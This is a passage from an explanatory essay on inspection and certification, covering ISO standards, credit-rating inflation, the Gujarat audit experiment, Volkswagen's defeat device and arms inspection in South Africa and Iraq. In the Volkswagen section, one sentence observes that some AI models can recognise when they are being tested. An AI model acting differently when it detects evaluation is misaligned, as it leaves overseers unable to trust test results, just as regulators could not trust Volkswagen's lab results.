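Accreditors in different countries also recognise one another's work, so a buyer in Brazil can rely on a certificate from Korea. ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* explains that a single organisation, Global ACI, took over managing these agreements on 1 January 2026. A factory's customer may therefore depend on a certifier, an accreditor and an international association, none of which has the job of measuring how much the factory pollutes.

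### What certified companies gained

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, comparing those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that didn't. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment, total payroll and average pay grew faster. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

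Companies choose whether to seek a certificate, so a simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies could be badly wrong about a standard's effect. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, half are well run and half are badly run. Each year, 2% of the well-run companies and 8% of the badly run ones fail. One hundred companies adopt the standard, and 80 of them are well run. Even if the standard has no effect, 3.2% of adopters will fail in a year, compared with 5.2% of the rest.

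Levine and Toffel reduced this problem by matching. They used what they knew about each company to estimate its chance of adopting the standard in a given year, then compared adopters with non-adopters that had been about equally likely to adopt. They had plenty of non-adopters to choose from, because only about six of every 1,000 annual observations in the data for this step recorded an adoption.

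Matching accounts only for differences that appear in the data, and the quality and plans of a company's managers are hard to observe. A company that expects to close next year is unlikely to pay for a three-year certificate. Another may seek one because it is about to win a large contract, which would then explain its growth. These possibilities matter most for the survival result.

If certified suppliers are less likely to fail, the certificate is useful to a buyer whether it made them stronger or only attracted companies that were already strong. The British companies that kept their audits when the law no longer required them sent a similar signal. But a manager deciding whether to adopt the standard needs to know how much of the benefit it caused. Some of that benefit may have come at the expense of uncertified competitors, if buyers moved their orders to certified companies.

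### Certificates without much change

Research on ISO 14001 is less encouraging. Yin and Schmeidler's *Why Do Standardized ISO 14001 Environmental Management Systems Lead to Heterogeneous Environmental Outcomes?* (2009) reviews studies that reached opposite conclusions about whether the standard reduces pollution. Several found that certification added little for a plant that already had an environmental management system. In those cases, the benefit may have come from the plant's own system, and the outside audit may have contributed mostly recognition.

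One explanation for the conflicting results is symbolic adoption, in which an organisation holds a certificate but its daily practice changes little. In a 2007 study, the management scholar Olivier Boiral examined nine certified Canadian organisations. In some, employees and production managers used ISO 14001 and changed how they worked, but in others few employees took part and nobody seriously questioned existing practices. This "ritual" adoption tended to occur where outside pressure to have a certificate was strong. The study shows how symbolic adoption happens, but nine organisations are too few to show how common it is.

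Yin and Schmeidler looked for the same differences in a survey of all American ISO 14001 certificate holders. Plants that had made the standard part of their daily operations were more likely to report better environmental performance, and they gave the certificate more of the credit. Plants that had added specific targets and tracked their progress, which the standard leaves to each company, were also more likely to report improvement. However, the plants assessed themselves, and managers who have worked hard on a system have a reason to believe it succeeded.

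If careful implementation matters this much, studies could easily disagree. Suppose careful adopters cut pollution by 10% and symbolic adopters don't cut it at all. In a sample where four-fifths of the plants were careful, the average cut would be 8%. If only one-fifth were careful, it would be 2%, which researchers could easily miss.

A 2011 study by Aravind and Christmann, cited in *The dark side of ISO 14001* (Ferrón Vílchez, 2017), supports this explanation. It found that certified plants that had put little time or money into their systems had no better environmental performance than uncertified plants. Ferrón Vílchez also analysed an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) survey of 1,961 factories in seven countries, about a third of them certified. The more a factory had adopted environmental practices without achieving significant improvements, the more likely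 it was to hold an ISO 14001 certificate.

This doesn't prove that certificates attract companies that only want to look good. A factory with serious pollution problems might have more reason to seek a certificate and also find improvement harder. Managers at 53% of the factories called corporate image very important, but those factories were only slightly more likely to be certified (a correlation of 0.08). Only about a quarter of the surveyed factories returned the OECD's questionnaire, and they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

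A related analysis of 1,214 factories separated certification from the work behind it. Ferrón-Vílchez (2016), in *Does Symbolism Benefit Environmental and Business Performance* *in the Adoption of ISO 14001?*, sorted them like this:

| | Monitors few environmental impacts | Monitors many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No certificate | Passive | Invisible |
| Certificate | Symbolic | Factual |

Only the certified factories that monitored many impacts had real improvements in both environmental and business performance. Certification may therefore bring some benefit to a company that also does this monitoring. This analysis used the same OECD survey as the later study, so it does not independently support that study. A buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell a "symbolic" factory from a "factual" one.

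Auditors find it hard to tell them apart too. They compare a company's practice with its own procedures, so modest procedures are easier to satisfy, and staff can update neglected records before a scheduled visit. The US Environmental Protection Agency tried a stricter approach in its voluntary Performance Track programme. Members had to publish annual results, and the agency could remove those that made no progress. The agency closed the programme in 2009.

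### Responsible Care

After a leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the American chemical industry worried that one company's accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. In the late 1980s, its main trade association tried to win the public's trust by making a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Member companies promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealings with their neighbours, but they assessed their own progress, without outside inspectors.

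In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox published a study of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, using data on American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After joining, they improved more slowly than companies outside the programme.

Outsiders could not tell good members from bad, as in Akerlof's used-car market, so a company could share the programme's reputation without paying for cleaner production. King and Lenox thought voluntary codes would be hard to sustain without explicit penalties for members that broke them.

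The programme did have some benefit, however. Two 2013 studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found that members' plants had fewer accidents than comparable plants outside the programme, but emitted more toxic air pollution. An explosion can ruin the company that causes it, so members had their own reasons to follow safety advice. Routine pollution mostly harms other people, and an unverified promise to reduce it seems to have had little effect. The association later required members to get outside certification.

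### Why some countries adopted so much more than others

In December 1999 the world had 14,106 certified ISO 14001 sites. Japan had 3,015 and Britain 1,492. The United States had 636, or 4.5% of the total. Sweden had more, with 851, although the American economy was more than 30 times as large.

Delmas attributes this partly to fear of exposure. A company preparing for ISO 14001 might discover that it was breaking an environmental law, and in some cases it would have to report the violation. It also had to keep records of matters no law covered, such as minor spills, and opponents in a lawsuit could use those records as evidence. European governments had set up certification systems that companies trusted, and they gave companies technical help. American companies were unsure how regulators would treat what an audit revealed.

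The same audit was riskier for American companies than for European ones because of what others might do with the results, so the American companies that stayed out had not necessarily polluted more than the European companies that joined. States that refuse weapons inspections often have a similar worry. Delmas supports the argument with surveys of 140 companies in Europe and 152 in the United States, but the two regions also differed in other ways, including how much customers cared about the certificate.

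A certificate is worth more to a supplier when more customers accept it. Suppose a supplier spends 4 on each customer that insists on its own audit, and a certificate costs 30. The certificate isn't worth buying if five customers accept it instead of an audit, which saves 20, but it is if ten do, which saves 40. As more suppliers obtain certificates, more customers find it convenient to ask for one, which persuades more suppliers to get certified. Because of this feedback, which economists call a network effect, two similar industries can have very different rates of adoption because one started earlier.

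A large buyer can speed up adoption. In 1999 Ford and General Motors told their suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certificates over the next few years. ISO 9001 had already become a condition of doing business in many markets, and Delmas notes that companies often sought it whether or not they expected it to improve quality. A supplier in that position has little choice about being inspected and may do only enough to pass. Pressure from buyers probably explains much of the spread of these standards and some of the symbolic adoption.

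According to Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), there were 1,611,729 valid ISO 9001 certificates and 739,390 valid ISO 14001 certificates at the end of 2025. Both figures were about 9% higher than those for 2024 in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025). ISO published a new edition of ISO 9001 on 16 September 2026, and Global ACI (2026) has set a three-year transition for companies to adapt. From 31 March 2028, accredited certifiers may issue new certificates only for the new edition.

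The totals leave out certificates from unaccredited certifiers, and ISO (2014) has warned that they fluctuate from year to year despite its efforts to keep them consistent. The ISO 9001 count fell by about a third in 2023. Kline, in *ISO 9001 Certification Number*, traces the fall to missing figures from China, so it does not show that companies gave up their certificates.

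## When the inspected party paid the inspector or knew the test, 1970 to 2015

Companies usually choose and pay their own certifiers and auditors, but credit rating agencies originally charged investors, as Moody's did in 1909. In 1970 Moody's began to charge the companies whose bonds it rated, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. Standard & Poor's (S&P) made the same change in July 1974.

A credit rating is only a few letters long, so an investor who pays for it can easily share it with people who haven't. Charging borrowers instead solves that problem, but a borrower wants a high rating whether or not it is accurate, and can take its business to another agency if it doesn't get one. Pagano and Volpin (2010), in *Credit Ratings Failures and Policy Options*, favour making investors pay again, but warn that sharing could cut the agencies' income and leave them less reason to do careful work.

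### Two agencies, four years apart

Moody's and S&P began charging borrowers at different times, so researchers can use one agency as a benchmark for the other. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared. If the bonds had become safer, Moody's ratings should have risen as well.

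S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average, which lowered the yield investors demanded by roughly 10 basis points and saved the borrower about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. The ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if S&P was trying to please its most valuable customers.

Bonsall studied the same two switches and defended the agencies. A company that hires an agency has a reason to show it private information, such as plans and forecasts, so a higher rating might reflect good news the agency has learned. In *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), he found that when an issuer-paid agency was the more optimistic of the two agencies, the company tended to be more profitable later. Issuer-paid ratings also became better and earlier predictors of default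 than investor-paid ratings.

Higher ratings can be both more informative and slightly too generous. If an agency learns more about every company and then slightly raises the ratings of its best customers, its ratings may still rank companies more accurately than before. Bonsall's results make it hard to argue that issuer-pays ruined corporate ratings in the 1970s. But an ordinary company's accounts are public, and investors can compare its rating with decades of experience. The agencies later rated securities that were much harder for anyone else to check.

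### How risky loans became AAA bonds

A collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, is a pool of loans or bonds that pays several classes of investors, called tranches, in order. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after the tranches below it have lost everything. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, note that this order of payment makes some securities safer than the average loan in the pool and others riskier.

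For example, suppose a pool holds ten loans of $100 each. Each loan has a 10% chance of default, and a loan that defaults pays nothing. Suppose also that an agency gives its top grade, AAA, to any tranche with less than a 0.2% chance of a loss. No loan comes close to qualifying by itself.

If the loans default independently, the chance of five or more defaults is 0.16%. The arranger can therefore set aside $400 of junior tranches to absorb the first four defaults and sell the other $600 as AAA.

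Now suppose the loans share a risk. In four years out of five the economy is healthy and each loan has a 5% chance of default, but in the fifth year house prices fall and the chance is 30%. The average is still 10%, but many defaults at once are now far more likely.

| Number of defaults | Chance if loans are independent | Chance if they share a downturn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 or more | 1.3% | 7.1% |
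| 5 or more | 0.16% | 3.0% |
| 6 or more | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| 7 or more | less than 0.001% | 0.21% |
| 8 or more | close to zero | 0.03% |

The junior tranches must now absorb seven defaults, so only $300 can be AAA. If the agency wrongly assumes the loans default independently and approves $600, investors in the "AAA" tranche face a 3% chance of loss, about 18 times what they were told. Correlation, the tendency of loans to default together, can therefore matter as much to the grade as the quality of the loans. It is also harder to estimate, because a long period of rising house prices contains few examples of many borrowers defaulting at once.

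The agencies calculated this by simulating thousands of possible outcomes for a pool. They worked out how large a loss an AAA tranche had to survive, then checked whether the tranches below it could absorb that much.

Pagano and Volpin describe a 2006 security backed by 3,949 subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) worth $881 million. The top five of its 17 tranches, nearly 80% of the total, were rated AAA. Only 52% of the loans had full documents on the borrower's income and assets, and 38% were for homes in California.

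Other arrangers then bought tranches of such deals and put them into CDOs. Benmelech and Dlugosz examined CDOs of this kind and found that about 75% of the underlying mortgages dated from 2005 and 2006. Mixing tranches from different deals gave little protection because so many of the loans depended on the same house prices.

### Grades beyond the model

Investment banks that put CDOs together could use the agencies' rating software free of charge. They could try different mixtures of loans and tranches before asking for a rating, which helped them design a pool that only just passed. But the AAA tranches they sold were larger than even this method produced.

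For *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2009), Griffin and Tang obtained one leading agency's model results for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. On average, the AAA share of a CDO was 12.1 percentage points larger than the agency's own model supported. The adjustments were largest in the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, where the model supported an AAA share of 42.6% and the agency approved 69.4%. In the top fifth, the model supported about 85% and the agency added almost nothing.

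Griffin and Tang found that the adjustments were not explained by good reasons an agency might have to depart from its model, such as an experienced manager or insurance on the deal. CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely, so the agency's judgement had made its ratings less accurate.

They also found that more than 90% of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met only the agency's default standard for AA, one grade lower. They estimated that the model and the published standard would have given the average AAA tranche a rating of BBB, near the bottom of what cautious investors will buy.

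The agency's own staff did not all agree with its ratings. One team rated new CDOs and dealt with the banks, and a separate surveillance team monitored the CDOs afterwards with the same model. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang compared the two teams' assumptions for 355 CDOs, using surveillance reports from the first six months. The surveillance team assumed correlations about 15% higher and was much more likely to mark the loans down than up. Its assumptions predicted later downgrades better. Under those assumptions, about a fifth of the CDOs had an AAA tranche that should have failed the test, but the agency did not change the ratings.

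The surveillance team was not trying to win deals, which fits the view that fees influenced the first rating. It may also have known more than the team that gave the first rating, because banks often finished filling a pool after the agency had rated it. But the gap between the two teams was just as clear for pools that were already complete.

### Few customers with a lot of business

DeAngelo's theory of auditing gives one reason issuer-pays did more harm here than in the 1970s. If one bank supplies a fifth of an agency's business, the agency gains from pleasing that bank unless the chance of being found out and losing all its customers is above one in five. A few banks arranged a large share of CDOs and mortgage securities, and they brought the agencies new ones every few months.

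Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, tested whether rating agencies favoured their bigger customers. They studied 672 deals, most of them European, and controlled for the quality of the loans and the protection built into each deal. They also compared the ratings each issuer got from different agencies, since better loans should raise its ratings at all of them. Agencies gave better ratings to issuers that brought them more business. The favouritism was greater for complicated deals and during the boom of 2004 to 2006, when an agency had less reason to fear that anyone would notice.

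Banks could also shop for ratings by asking several agencies and using only the highest rating. This inflates ratings even when every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies rate a bond independently, and each is equally likely to rate it one step too low, correctly or one step too high. A bank that picks the highest of the three gets too high a rating about 70% of the time and too low a rating about 4% of the time.

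By the logic of unraveling, investors should have treated a missing second rating as bad news. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that agencies were more likely to downgrade a tranche that had only one rating. But more than 80% of tranches had two or three, so shopping cannot explain most of the failures. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found the opposite pattern among AAA tranches of CDOs, where those rated by both Moody's and S&P were more likely to default than those rated by only one. They conclude that the agencies matched each other's generous ratings to stay competitive. If so, a second rating gave investors little protection, because both agencies were competing for the same customers.

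### The downgrades of 2007 and 2008

By early 2008 the AAA grade was common in structured finance (securities backed by pools of loans) and very rare among companies, although S&P had assured investors that it meant the same thing for both. Pagano and Volpin quote Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, who counted 12 AAA companies in the world in January 2008 and 64,000 AAA structured products. His figures exaggerate the contrast a little, since one deal can contain several AAA tranches. But the agency Fitch reported in 2007 that 60% of structured products were AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bond issues.

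When house prices fell, subprime borrowers across the United States began to default together. Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches in 2007 and 2008, and Benmelech and Dlugosz found that nearly a third of them had been AAA. The average downgrade rose from 2.5 steps on Moody's scale in 2006 to 5.6 in 2008. Citigroup alone wrote off $34 billion on CDOs backed by mortgages and similar loans.

Benmelech and Dlugosz put much of the blame on models that underestimated how many borrowers would default in the same downturn. Most CDOs had similar structures, so one mistake affected thousands of securities. An honest agency could have made that mistake, but it does not explain why an agency would go beyond its own model, ignore its surveillance team or favour banks that brought more business. The models were probably already too optimistic, and commercial pressure made the ratings less accurate still.

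### Rules written around ratings

In 1931, American regulators first told banks to treat highly rated bonds more favourably, and ratings then spread into many other rules. Efing and Hau cite a count of at least 44 SEC rules that used ratings in June 2008. Banks, insurers and brokers could hold less capital against highly rated securities, and pension funds often could not buy anything below a certain grade.

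These rules gave some investors a reason to want inflated ratings too. Suppose an insurer must hold $1 of its own money for every $100 of AAA bonds and $5 for every $100 of BBB bonds. With $10 million, it can own $1 billion of AAA bonds or $200 million of BBB bonds. A bond rated AAA but as risky as a BBB bond appeals to this insurer if it pays slightly more than other AAA bonds, even if the insurer's own analysts doubt the rating. The borrower, the agency and the buyer all benefit from the inflated rating, at least until the bond defaults. Investors who are free to ignore ratings can stop using an agency that gets them wrong, but the rules sustain demand for its ratings.

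The rules don't fully explain why so many securities were rated AAA. Benmelech and Dlugosz point out that money market funds, for example, could also buy AA bonds, yet arrangers typically sold 70% to 85% of a deal as AAA. They suggest that many investors regarded AAA as safe and everything below it as risky, so banks made what those investors would buy.

### Ratings after the fees had stopped

Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, argues that ratings did not become accurate when the fees stopped, which would mean that fees were not the only reason for inflated ratings. Sales of new subprime bonds fell from $509 billion in 2006 to almost nothing in 2008, so S&P had no new business to win in that market.

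In July 2008, analysts at the bank UBS named 257 subprime bonds that they expected to lose all their value, and every one eventually did. S&P still rated 39 of them investment grade (BBB- or higher). Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked skill. He argues that S&P had made money for decades without being good at judging credit risk, and that it could not judge that risk accurately by the time accuracy mattered.

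Lucas's evidence shows that removing the fees for new ratings was not enough to correct the old ones. It is less convincing about the role of skill. An agency that downgrades a bond admits that its earlier rating was wrong, which may help investors who want to sue, and the same banks were still paying S&P for other ratings. At the agency that Griffin and Tang studied, the surveillance team already had better figures. Lucas also relies on forecasts he had helped publish at UBS, which had good analysts but still wrote off nearly $22 billion on CDOs of this kind.

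In 2015 S&P paid $1.5 billion to settle a US government lawsuit that accused it of inflating ratings for profit. American regulators have since removed ratings from their rules for banks, but borrowers still choose and pay the main agencies.

### Enron's auditor

Auditors had faced a similar scandal a few years earlier. Enron, an energy company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. It had kept large debts out of its accounts by placing them in partnerships, some of which its own finance chief ran. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services.

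Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as the investigation of the company advanced. A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm did not recover.

The Enron case is hard to reconcile with the theory that a large firm's other clients keep it honest. Enron brought in less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, yet Andersen failed to stand up to it and collapsed as a result. But the Houston partners who dealt with Enron depended on it much more than the firm as a whole did. If they objected, they could immediately lose their most important client, while partners around the world would share the damage from a scandal.

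The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to hand over to a colleague after five years. Three former SEC chairmen also wanted companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress did not require it. The Act moved the job of hiring the auditor from the managers who prepare the accounts to a committee of independent directors, but the company still paid the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a reform of auditors' incentives in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, where they wrote that they knew of no earlier reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed those incentives.

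### An experiment in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting factories to have a yearly environmental audit since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution in the air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. On paper, the system had some safeguards, such as barring firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and letting the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports.

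Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. Taking and testing the samples properly at a typical textile factory would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were evidently not doing all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment that began in 2009. They took all 473 eligible factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

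- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These repeat visits were called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

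The other factories kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the colleges to some of these factories too, without telling the auditors in advance. The results for particulates, or fine particles in smoke, showed that the ordinary audits were unreliable.

| Particulates at factories under the old system | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
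| Just below it (75–100% of the limit) | 73% | 19% |
| Well below it | 20% | 22% |

Auditors seem to have skipped the measurements and written down numbers slightly under the limit, which cost nothing and were unlikely to attract attention. Some factories polluted less than the auditors reported, which suggests that the auditors had not taken measurements there either. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that the factory met the limit.

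Under the new rules, the share of false readings fell by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Auditors already knew how to measure pollution, and they did it once they no longer profited from lying.

Back-checks made lying risky even though they covered only a fifth of the readings. If each reading had an independent 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who invented ten had about an 11% chance that none of them would be checked. In the first year the researchers set no penalty for inaccurate work, but auditors may have feared losing future assignments.

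### Cleaner factories, up to a point

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, mostly from their waste water. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

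The regulator's habits explain this pattern. In over 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or cut off its power. It did so in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate inspection changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on the result, because a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report and so had little reason to spend money on cleaning up.

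Duflo and colleagues changed all the rules at once, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also argue that the rules depended on one another. An auditor with higher pay and no back-checks could take the money without reporting more accurately, and one who faced back-checks but still relied on the factory to rehire him would have a reason to be lenient. By a tentative estimate, the whole package cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth about $7,300.

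Two years may be too short to show whether such a system lasts, since factories could eventually find ways to influence the colleges that do the back-checks. About 30% of the eligible factories filed no audit in a typical year, and the new rules did not clearly change that. Still, the experiment is much stronger evidence than the bond studies about who should pay an inspector, because it assigned factories to the new system at random.

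### Cars that recognized the test

Factories in both groups knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their pollution controls that day and switch them off afterwards. Volkswagen similarly programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and weaken their pollution controls at other times.

A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a new model in the United States. It has to submit the results of a standard laboratory test, in which the car follows a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers. The carmaker also has to describe any device that changes how the emissions controls work, according to Volkswagen's plea agreement with the Justice Department. The EPA will not certify a car with a "defeat device", which weakens those controls in normal driving without a good reason, such as protecting the engine.

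Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that could detect when a car was undergoing a laboratory emissions test. In the test, a car on rollers runs through a known sequence of speeds while its steering wheel barely moves. When the software detected the test, the car kept its emissions within the limit. On the road, the car switched to a different mode. According to government charges reported by the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, it then emitted nitrogen oxides, which can damage the lungs, at levels sometimes more than 40 times the American limit.

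Repeating the test would not have exposed the cheating, because these cars passed every time they were on the rollers. A bigger sample can catch an auditor or factory that cheats only some of the time. Honest laboratory staff could measure the cars' emissions correctly and still learn nothing about their emissions on the road. Any predictable test has this weakness if the thing being tested can recognize the test, as some AI models now can.

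The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure diesel emissions in ordinary driving. The engineers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on motorways, in cities and on hills in California. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that one car emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. The third generally met the limit, except on hilly rural roads.

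The first two cars had also passed the standard test at a California government laboratory, with about half the permitted emissions or less, which made their road results suspicious. Some difference was normal, because real driving is usually harder on a car than a laboratory test. But the engineers had started their road tests with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions, and they had checked the cars for faults and found none. They also drove the second car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, mostly on motorways, and it still averaged six times the limit.

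The report did not name the manufacturers or accuse anyone of cheating, and it warned against drawing conclusions about other cars from a sample of three. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later confirmed that the two cars with the worst emissions were Volkswagens. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the study's funding at only about $69,000.

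A high reading on the road does not by itself prove that a carmaker cheated. Many diesel vehicles pollute more on the road than in certification tests, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition, which lists poor maintenance and badly designed tests among the possible reasons. Volkswagen took advantage of this uncertainty by blaming technical problems. It recalled cars for a software update in December 2014, but California officials kept testing and found that the updated cars still broke the limit. The EPA and California then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the difference between the road and test results.

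Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used a defeat device. PBS reported that the American case covered about 600,000 cars and that the company agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. It also had to accept an independent monitor, whom the Justice Department would choose from candidates Volkswagen proposed.

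## Arms inspection since 1991, from Iraq to the end of New START

Iraq, like Volkswagen after its emissions scandal, had little choice about accepting inspection. After it lost the Gulf War in 1991, the United Nations required it to let inspectors confirm that it had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. South Africa, which had secretly built nuclear bombs, opened itself to inspectors at about the same time. Both countries had abandoned their weapons by the mid-1990s. The inspectors accepted South Africa's account within two years, but the United States never believed Iraq and invaded it in 2003.

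### South Africa's uranium

South Africa completed six nuclear bombs and made the uranium core for a seventh. In November 1989 its government decided to stop, and workers then took the bombs apart and melted down their uranium. In 1991 the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance with the treaty, a list of its nuclear material. The government listed the uranium from the bombs but did not say where it had come from.

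Inspectors could weigh the uranium South Africa had listed, but showing that the country had not kept some back was much harder. According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), they compared the uranium that had gone into the enrichment plants with what had come out. Enrichment splits natural uranium into a small amount rich in uranium-235, the form a bomb needs, and a large amount of waste with less of it. The total uranium-235 stays the same.

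Suppose a plant takes in 100,000 kg of natural uranium, which contains 711 kg of uranium-235. It reports 200 kg of product that is 90% uranium-235 (180 kg) and 99,800 kg of waste that is 0.50% uranium-235 (499 kg). That leaves 32 kg of uranium-235 unexplained. The plant's owners might have hidden it, or the waste might actually be 0.53% uranium-235, in which case it contains 529 kg and only 2 kg is missing.

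The first calculations for South Africa's plants showed gaps like this. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from an American government laboratory, former inspectors recall that South African staff had luckily broken their own rules by keeping 15 years of operating records. The inspectors reworked the figures, had the FBI and other agencies date samples of the records, and measured drums of waste. The gap for the plant that had made the bomb material shrank to a size that normal errors could explain.

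In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about South Africa's nuclear bombs. The leader of the inspection team later said the inspectors would have had to raise the matter themselves if he had not, because the country had more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor could need. De Klerk's government had destroyed most of the secret weapons documents in the week before the announcement.

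Even so, enough evidence survived for inspectors to match serial numbers on the remaining bomb parts with the logbooks for each weapon, and South Africa let them into every site they asked to see. It guarded the bomb designs closely, so only the team leader and a colleague who understood Afrikaans checked the design papers, spending about four days in a vault. Trucks then took the papers into the desert to be burned. By September 1993 the IAEA had carried out 22 missions and more than 150 inspections.

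The inspectors said it was "reasonable to conclude" that the figures for the bomb material were consistent, but they never proved that nothing was missing. They also had not resolved a gap in the figures for a second plant, which made uranium unsuitable for bombs. South Africa kept its weapons-grade uranium, which the Carnegie Endowment (2004) estimated at about 330 kg, under IAEA inspection.

### Saddam Hussein's palaces

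Iraq began with much less credibility. It had hidden most of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War and hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards. War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap* recounts that Saddam Hussein ordered the destruction of his banned weapons in the summer of 1991 but did not keep the records that could have proved it. When his son-in-law defected in 1995, Iraq had to admit far more about its biological weapons, and inspectors concluded that it was probably hiding still more.

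Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that UN sanctions would stay if Iraq's leaders denied everything, but that further admissions also made an end to sanctions less likely. In the unraveling argument, a seller gains by disclosing good news, but for Iraq each true statement also confirmed an earlier lie. The CIA found in a 2006 review, quoted by PJ Media (2012), that most of what Iraq was saying by the end of 1995 was accurate.

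Iraq still obstructed the inspectors, and Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so mainly to protect Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. The CIA had people in the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost all the obstruction occurred at sensitive sites such as Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office. The palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and managing his bodyguards.

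Some investigators concluded after the war that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons. That could explain why he was vague about them, but not why Iraq resisted most at the places where he was vulnerable. In recordings captured after the invasion, Saddam and his officials discussed whether particular inspections would endanger the regime. Other causes probably contributed. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for the weapons after the invasion, found that Iraq had refused long-term monitoring until November 1993 because it equated the inspectors' presence with continued sanctions. Braut-Hegghammer also found that the government had trouble making its subordinates cooperate.

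American officials were wrong about the weapons but had some reason to distrust Saddam, who planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. They mostly read his obstruction as proof that he was hiding weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed out that he might be protecting himself. Time magazine put the war's death toll at 4,486 American troops, 318 allied troops and "untold thousands" of Iraqis.

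Coe and Vaynman think Iraq would have accepted full inspection, and avoided the war, if inspection had not threatened the regime. The last months before the invasion give some reason to doubt that accepting inspection would have prevented it. Inspectors returned in November 2002, got prompt access to almost every site they chose, including palaces, and found no stocks of banned weapons. The United States still invaded the following March. It may have been too late by then for Iraq to win back any trust, or the American government may have wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors found.

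South Africa's openness therefore doesn't show that Iraq could have won trust by behaving the same way. South Africa's leaders were already negotiating an end to white minority rule and wanted normal relations with the world. No foreign power was using the inspectors to overthrow them, so full access posed little risk to them.

### What New START revealed

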